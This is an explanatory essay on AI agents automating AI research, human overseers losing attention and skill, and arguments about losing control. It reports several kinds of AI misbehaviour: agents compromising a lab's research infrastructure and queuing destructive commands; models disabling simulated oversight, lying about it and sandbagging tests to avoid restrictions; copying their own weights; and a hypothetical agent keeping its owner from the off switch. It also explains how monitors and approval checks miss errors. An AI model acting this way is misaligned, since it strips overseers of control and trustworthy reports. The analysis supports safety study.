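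The result is consistent with OpenAI's figures and with Naam's argument that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizons suggest. An agent can carry out days of work on a well-defined task and still need someone to tell it that the task is no longer worthwhile.

### Has the pace of progress changed?

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling," according to Kwa, who cites the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. It found that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 2.5 times faster would speed up development only about 1.7 times. Anthropic has not published the method behind its judgment.

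A later outside estimate was higher. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark trend was higher than the one Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. It added that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies the effective research input by 1.6 each year even if researchers get no faster. New methods also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April report that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length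 before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not a reliable measure of the speedup. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in March 2026, but in METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report, citing the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objects that the report overlooks that AI could substantially accelerate development before full automation. The bottleneck formula supports this objection. If AI made 80% of the work 50 times faster, development would be more than four times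 faster overall, even with people still doing the other 20%.

### When the loop would feed itself

Even a large speed-up doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, each generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, and each one makes research 1.5 times faster. The next three generations then take 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months. If each generation makes research only 1.2 times faster, development slows down instead, and the next three generations take 13, 14.1 and 15.3 months.

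Human steps can also stop a loop that starts out accelerating. If people keep a fifth of the original work and don't get faster at it, the total speed-up can never exceed 5 times, slightly less than four successive gains of 1.5 times would produce. To keep accelerating, the laboratory would have to let agents do more of the choosing and judging, the steps through which people have most of their influence over the result. Limited computing power or the time needed to fit new tools into a company's work could slow the loop earlier.

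No published figure shows which of these cases holds. To find out, researchers would need to know how much each model speeds up the search for improvements and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Safety research

Agents can also speed up AI safety research. One problem in this field is how people could train a model more capable than themselves. Researchers study a version of this problem by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to do this. Its developers reported that the agents got better results than people did in a limited comparison.

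A program could score that experiment by how well the stronger model performed, but much safety research has no such score. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a new safety method has fixed the problem or only taught the model to conceal it. Agents may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, even in a laboratory that values both equally.

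How laboratories divide their resources also matters. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development and made up about 12% of its AI-driven research. Anthropic seems to have used agents for safety work at least as readily as for other research, although it cautions that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. Outsiders know little more about the split. Globaia reports that, before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

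### The oversight gap

Faster research gives people more to check. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A laboratory may have skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools but achieve less oversight than it could, because using them would cost money or delay a project.

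Automating AI research can make it easier for humans to oversee. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and agents leave detailed logs of their work. A laboratory can also monitor an agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. But researchers may spend the time they save on more experiments, which also need checking. If a laboratory produces eight times as much code with the same hours of human review, reviewers have on average an eighth as long for each line. People who stop doing the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge needed to recognise errors. And if each new model is a larger advance than the last, a single unchecked decision to train or release one can do more harm.

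According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

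These numbers measure how much checking takes place, but not how much bad behaviour it catches. A monitor may block few actions because the agents behave well or because it misses most harmful actions. Staff might review only fifty cases a week because no others need a person's attention or because they don't have time to read more.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, some of which would help distinguish these possibilities. A laboratory could instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of its research environment and count how often the monitors detect it. It could compare the defects found in finished work with the amount of review that work had received. It could also record how much time researchers spend on oversight, how often agents try to subvert real research, and which actions agents may take without approval. No single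 measure is enough, because a larger role for agents in major decisions and a rising defect rate in their work would be much more worrying together than either would be alone.

The public now sees mostly what companies choose to release. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could find out whether the monitors work, but they would still depend on the company to keep the records they need to check.

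Restricting a company's riskiest model can reduce work on that model but hardly change the total amount of training the company has to oversee, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it added further restrictions only for its most capable model, Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved other experiments onto the free processors, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

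## How human oversight weakens as autonomy grows

Human oversight can weaken even when every approval step stays in place. As an agent does more of the work, the person overseeing it has more to read, pays less attention to each item, loses track of the work's progress and may in time lose the skill to judge it. Psychologists described most of these problems in factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed.

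Much of that research builds on an argument about industrial plants in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then leave operators to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over well requires knowledge and practice that operators used to get from running the plant by hand. Automating the easy parts of the job can therefore make the hard parts harder.

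### More than anyone can read

Suppose the web-shop owner lets her agent rebuild the checkout overnight. In the morning she finds 4,000 changed lines of code, a log of several hundred commands and a one-page summary. She will probably read the summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what else she would have to follow to oversee the work properly, including the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the inputs it gave them and every change of plan. Agents produce this material faster than people can review it. A summary is an imperfect substitute because agents sometimes misreport why they did something or conceal a failure.

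Bainbridge saw the same difficulty with control computers and called monitoring them "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it.

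People can more easily oversee work they don't understand when they can test the result. The owner of an online shop can enter a discount code at a new checkout built by an AI and see whether the total is right, even if she can't read the software. But that test won't reveal that the software also writes customers' card numbers to an unprotected file.

Reviewers of open-source AI projects seem to be spreading their attention more thinly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares early 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written code, with the second quarter of 2026. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, the share that got a human review hardly changed, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the figure was 36%. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted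 183% more code. If reviewers had made the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would have fallen to about 35%. They may therefore be working as hard as before on nearly three times as much code, although cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

### Approval fatigue

People also stop looking closely at things even when they have time to read them. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm isn't working.

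Nearly all of an agent's requests for approval are harmless, so users can get into the habit of saying yes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal. Users may also reject a plan because they wanted something else, rather than because they noticed a danger. Testing whether users notice dangerous requests would require showing them some.

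Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, judged the same commands.

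| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may be a selection effect, since people who click through quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Most of them either weren't reading closely from the start or didn't recognise the danger.

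The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned them and used the result to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than the owner of a live shop would be. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in the sessions, and a reviewer who blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Still, people protecting their own work would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match auto mode.

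People may not pay attention even when they have something at stake. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

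### Losing track of the situation

An overseer who reads every request may still not know enough about the state of the work to step in. Psychologists call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which means noticing what matters in a system at a given moment and understanding what it means. In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that supports decisions, and then had the program fail. People with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions after the failure. How much control participants had kept beforehand made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

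Bainbridge describes how plant operators keep in mind the results of their recent predictions and decisions, knowledge that takes time to build up. Operators taking over manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If the web-shop's checkout starts rejecting every card at 3 a.m., an owner who made the evening's changes herself already suspects one of them, while an owner whose agent made them must first find out what it did. The second owner can avoid this problem by restoring yesterday's version, as Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. But some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep running while someone works out what is wrong.

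The main statistical evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, or DOA. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount and defend its result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness.

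The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was about −0.90. But only two of them measured this, so the figure is suggestive at best. If the pattern is real, it matters for AI agents because they choose and carry out actions.

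Most of the 18 experiments used students doing fairly simple tasks, and some researchers doubt that the result applies to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operating crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from one are a poor guide to the other.

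Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test their claim. The automation helped crews follow procedures and kept working throughout. A valve in the plant failed instead, and good support software might well help people deal with a bad valve. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what their current values were. They had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues accept that their own evidence didn't come from real operators doing complex work, and call the question open.

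For someone overseeing an AI agent, each result may apply to a different kind of failure. If the shop's hosting service breaks down while the agent keeps working, the agent may help the owner understand what happened, as the software seems to have helped the nuclear crews. If the agent itself made the mistake, the meta-analysis is the better guide, because it covered failures of the automation. The size of the effect for skilled people in complex work remains unknown.

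### Skills that go unused

Over months or years, overseers may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who only monitor a system may lose their skill. They will probably have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Plants in the early 1980s could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. The most successful automated systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the largest investment in operator training.

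There is fairly direct evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *Comprehension Audits* reports that Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewing AI-written code requires reading and debugging, so a junior developer who learns this way may never become good at it.

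It is harder to show that AI makes experts lose skills they already have. A 2025 observational study in Poland found that doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced an AI system to help find them. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experts rely too heavily on AI at the edges of their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language, a skill the developer may never have had.

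How much a loss of skill weakens oversight depends on how the person was checking the work. A shop owner who can't read code has no such skill to lose, and she can still notice that orders have stopped. But a developer whose approval means "I have read this and it is safe" relies on being able to read code, so losing that skill makes the approval less reliable.

### When approvals become training data

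Mitchell and colleagues argue that these effects can reinforce one another, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Suppose the owner is tired and approves a repair because the agent's explanation sounds confident. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains the next version on it. That version writes smoother, more confident explanations, which she reads even less carefully. This is a case of reward hacking in which the exploited measure is the person's approval, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

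This loop is a possible one, and nobody seems to have observed all of it in an agent, but there is evidence for some of its parts. Users prefer and trust models that are too quick to agree with them, and they rate conversations favourably even when their beliefs are less accurate afterwards. Developers also train models on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer. A developer could look for the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality, such as how often approved changes later cause faults.

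### Helping people to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues group their proposed remedies under six headings. Developers would build some of them into the agent, and the organisations that use it would provide the rest.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the web shop |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The owner writes down what she thinks caused a fault before she sees the agent's explanation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent completes a whole repair and shows all the changes together, after automatic tests have checked what needs no judgement |
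| Monitoring of the overseer | The software sometimes plants a known error and suggests a break if she misses it |
| Training | A developer regularly repairs a fault without AI |
| Workload | Two people take turns overseeing a long job |
| Role design | The person who approves changes has no target for how many the shop publishes |

They recommend using several of these at once. Some, such as breaks and rotations, work even when the overseer doesn't realise that her judgement is slipping. Pilots already do something similar when they occasionally fly by hand to keep up their skills.

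Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on people who supervise AI agents is largely untested. Friction and solo practice also use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also acknowledge that recording how long someone takes over each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the records to judge performance.

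Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors, and telling the overseer to expect them, might avoid this problem. It would also measure what share of errors she catches, which an approval rate cannot do. Out of 20 planted errors, she would catch about three if she were as good as Anthropic's testers and about 18 if she were as good as auto mode. She could then use her catch rate to decide which jobs are worth reviewing.

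One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. This reply is only partly convincing, because experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. That suggests some people find a better way to oversee it than approving each step, although it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

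### Letting AI do the checking

Those users also illustrate the best reply to this argument, which is that oversight is changing form and need not decline. People can stop approving single commands and concentrate on setting limits, judging plans and testing results, while an automated check monitors every action. Bainbridge would have agreed in part, since she wanted alarms to do the monitoring. The human reviews that such a check replaces were often poor or absent. Anthropic reports that permission requests at the payroll company Gusto had been pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

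An automated check can also stop serious mistakes. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about two thousand running units of software, and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, the automated check, flagged the commands before they ran, whereas an engineer who had already reviewed fifty requests in a session might well have approved them.

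For routine work, the evidence favours automated review over constant human approval. The case for relying on people to judge plans is weaker. Users reject many plans, but reading a plan is useful only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Replacing people with AI also raises the problem of checks that miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, or six of 116. If the errors had been unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89% that auto mode caught alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, so one or two hard-to-recognise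 commands might explain the difference.

Two AI models may miss the same errors even more often than a person and a program can, especially if one company trained both on similar data. If a reviewing model accepts the same faulty argument as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistake. Another copy of the same model would add less protection than ordinary tests, a reviewer built differently from the agent, or a fresh human reviewer who sees only a few cases. A laboratory could measure the overlap by planting errors and recording which reviewers miss each one.

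It is also hard to reserve human review for high-stakes changes. Anthropic's advice to check these changes by hand is sensible if review requests are rare and clearly marked, because a person may take an unusual request more seriously than the hundredth routine one. But a user who has left everything else to the agent for months may no longer know the system well enough to judge the change. To be a useful last check, she has to keep doing some of the work she could leave to the agent.

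### Whether anyone still understands the work

Some researchers at AI laboratories already report that they are losing track of what their agents produce. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they don't understand why. If AI writes, reviews and explains the code, a person can approve all of it without being able to tell whether the explanations are true.

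*Comprehension Audits* proposes testing people's understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a laboratory trains its models, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have perhaps ninety minutes to explain, without AI help, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Someone in the group has to be able to answer each important question, but nobody has to explain more about a model's inner workings than the field understands. If the group fails, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until the group fills the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything.

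The auditors would examine only a sample. If staff can't adequately explain a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one case, but if *f* is 5%, that takes 90 audits. A small audit programme would therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss its early stages, unless auditors also looked for warning signs such as large changes that nobody had commented on.

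No leading laboratory has tried these audits, so nobody knows how well the grading would work or how much research time they would take. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income might hesitate to fail it. Staff might study their agents' work just before a meeting, so the proposal requires short notice and protects individuals from punishment. Competition could also lead laboratories to weaken the rules. Some people in the field would accept automated research without human inspection, but *Comprehension Audits* argues that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone shows it is adequate.

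The audits test whether people can explain a piece of work when they are rested and an expert is questioning them. People who pass could still, late in a long session, approve a command that would destroy that work.

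## The arguments about losing control

Loss of control is worse than weakened oversight, because people whose oversight has weakened can often still switch an agent off, restore a backup or hire someone who understands the work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. People can plan how to regain control in the first kind of case, but in the second they can only try to prevent the loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that AI systems might actively undermine control or people might passively give it up.

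Experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of this year's international review of AI safety. Much of the debate concerns three arguments with different premises, so evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

### A system that resists correction

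The oldest argument is about active loss of control. Bostrom, Carlsmith and others have made it in different forms. A simplified version runs:

1. An AI system will be able to carry out long plans, get past barriers and keep running when people try to stop it.
2. It will pursue an aim that its developers and users did not intend.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding correction will help it achieve that aim, so it will try to do both.
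4. It will have enough access to the outside world to succeed.
5. People will fail to stop it in time and will be unable to undo the result.

Suppose training has left the web-shop agent pursuing a high sales figure for its own sake. It could sell more with a bigger advertising budget, and it can't sell anything once its owner switches it off. It therefore has a reason to borrow money and to keep her away from the off switch, even though nobody trained it to seek money or survival.

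In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems fell well short of the capabilities needed to escape human control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves to new hardware, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server, but that is much easier than surviving a determined effort to find and delete the copy. The judgement about long tasks quickly became dated, because agents now complete much longer ones. There is much less evidence that an agent could survive people's attempts to remove it.

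Training can produce aims that nobody intended. The report describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. The argument depends on a stronger condition, that a system has an aim stable enough to guide it through many different situations. An agent that cheats on one test but repairs the next program honestly may have no such aim.

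Some laboratory evidence suggests that models avoid correction. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. That instruction comes close to asking for this behaviour, so other results are more informative. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. According to the report, such attempts usually fail in basic ways or are detected.

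How much reason an agent has to gather resources also depends on its goal. An agent whose only goal is to fix a discount code by noon gains little from a second server, while one with the goal of increasing sales indefinitely can always use more. The premise is therefore most plausible for agents with open-ended goals and long runs, both of which are ways of giving agents more autonomy.

Access is the factor people can influence most directly. The report says three features of an agent's surroundings affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are, what channels and resources the agent can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. An agent that manages cloud servers, for example, has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does. But the report predicts that competition will pressure companies to relax limits on access when they are expensive.

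The conclusion depends on all five premises being true, so modest differences of opinion about each premise lead to very different estimates of its probability. Someone who gives each premise a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 59% for the conclusion. At 50% each, the result is about 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Nobody has a good way to measure these probabilities. A single change could also raise several of them at once. Much faster AI development, for example, would produce more capable systems and leave people less time to build defences.

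### Keeping control without perfect alignment

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but denies that capable systems must therefore gain dangerous amounts of power. People can decide what a system is connected to, and the paper argues that this is a more promising defence than trying to guarantee that an all-powerful system has good aims.

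They prefer methods from computer security and engineering to having a person approve every action. They argue that such a reviewer either starts approving actions without checking them or makes the product so slow that a less safe rival wins. The shop's owner could instead give the agent a password for the test copy but not for the live order database. A circuit breaker could stop publication automatically when too many orders fail, and the system could make every change reversible. The owner would use audits and monitoring to look for problems that these limits missed. None of these methods requires the agent to share the owner's aims.

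Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will pay for such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence after deploying cars more aggressively. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only a few companies in an industry where crashes are visible and regulators can take cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, since social harms are hard to trace to a particular feed. They want regulation where market incentives fail, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

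AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Many hadn't waited for their institutions to approve it. Users of AI agents likewise often bypassed permission checks before companies offered a safer alternative.

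The AI Futures Project also thinks that control without alignment works only while AI remains close to human ability. A spam filter and a good password are adequate against an ordinary criminal, but an organisation facing a foreign intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. If AI systems became far better than people at finding weaknesses, it argues, companies would be in the second situation, and what those systems were trying to do would matter a great deal.

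The main disagreement is over how far AI will surpass human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who use AI tools, except in a few areas where speed is decisive. They add that better AI helps people detect deception as well as helping AI systems deceive. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for progress to stop near the human level and expects AI to speed up its own development. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about capability, the controls they propose could work for a long time. Even if they are wrong, the controls would still give people more time, and the AI Futures Project agrees.

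Some people who find loss of control implausible object to treating it as a measurable risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, which is known to be possible. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also depend on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

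The Covid example shows that waiting for proof can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that this danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor would still address it, through measures that help with many dangers, such as better protection for computer systems. They oppose restrictions that would leave powerful AI in a few hands, because they expect these to make society less able to cope with unexpected problems.

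Another objection is about their use of history. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not just another technology. A slow start in hospitals or law courts is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

### Many sensible delegations

People could also lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six claims, which reduce to five premises:

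1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push organisations to hand over both work and decisions, and those that refuse will fall behind.
4. As these institutions need people less, they will respond less to what people want.
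5. People will be unable to use one institution to correct another, because the same pressures affect them all.

The conclusion is that people would lose the power to take decisions back, although each decision to delegate had seemed sensible.

Competition could lead companies to dismiss the people who can take over from their AI agents. Suppose two rival shops each earn a profit of 10 and keep some staff for this purpose. If only one shop dismisses these staff, it can cut its prices and earn 13, while the other earns 6. If both do so, neither has an advantage, and each earns only 9 because it has lost its fallback. Each shop earns more by dismissing the staff, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both kept them.

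The premise that institutions depend on people has some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies have to consider what people want because people are their customers and staff, and governments need people as taxpayers and officials. But institutions also look after people for other reasons. Many countries support retired people, partly because they vote and partly because others care about them. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that such reasons can't last when hardly anyone is needed for work.

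It is also uncertain whether AI will replace most human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all mental work, unlike earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people to do others. They warn that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make replacement easier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into specifying what AI should do and controlling it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. Current agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*, but their success rate has risen severalfold in less than a year, so their current failures may not settle the question.

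Competition encourages delegation, and Anthropic's change to automatic approval is a small example of a company relaxing human checks that slow output. But Claude Code's users still made most of the planning decisions, and a company that delegates badly can lose customers. Delegation is dangerous when it succeeds, because a shop that relies on agents for years may save money every month and then find, when it wants to change course, that nobody remembers how to run the warehouse. The loss of skill among individual reviewers would then be a problem for the whole organisation.

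The premise that institutions can't correct one another seems the hardest to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by spending less on safety until regulation made them pay for it. A law could likewise require both shops in the example to keep trained staff, which would restore the profit of 10. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen, but industries have lobbied against safety rules before and often lost. The argument depends on political influence shifting faster than governments act.

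Even if all five premises held, people might not become poor. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a situation in which people live well on investments or public payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment may be harder to resist, because people with rising incomes would not notice that they had lost influence until they tried to use it.

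*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this argument and of a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that both also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress could be interrupted, however. If households lose their income, businesses that sell to them may fail, and a public backlash could restrict AI long before people became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run businesses to trade increasingly with one another. In that case, lost household income would no longer slow progress, but a public backlash still could.

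### Risk at every level of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a more practical argument that doesn't need an AI system with hidden aims or a transformed economy:

1. Each increase in autonomy transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The risks to people grow with each transfer.
3. A fully autonomous agent can write and run code beyond any limits set in advance, so it could override the control that remains.
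4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this.

Developers should therefore build only agents that leave people some control. The paper's scale has five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Rewords a product description |
| Router | Which prepared path to follow | Sends a complaint to refunds or deliveries |
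| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what input | Looks up the order a customer mentions |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Traces a lost parcel and arranges a replacement |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs a new program for planning deliveries |

Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They find that it brings only added risks for nine of them, including safety, privacy and security, and both risks and benefits for the other five, such as efficiency and assistance to users. For instance, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can buy things could also empty the account. The findings are based on research papers, industry surveys, news reports and product marketing. They identify plausible ways for harm to happen but don't measure how often it happens at each level of autonomy.

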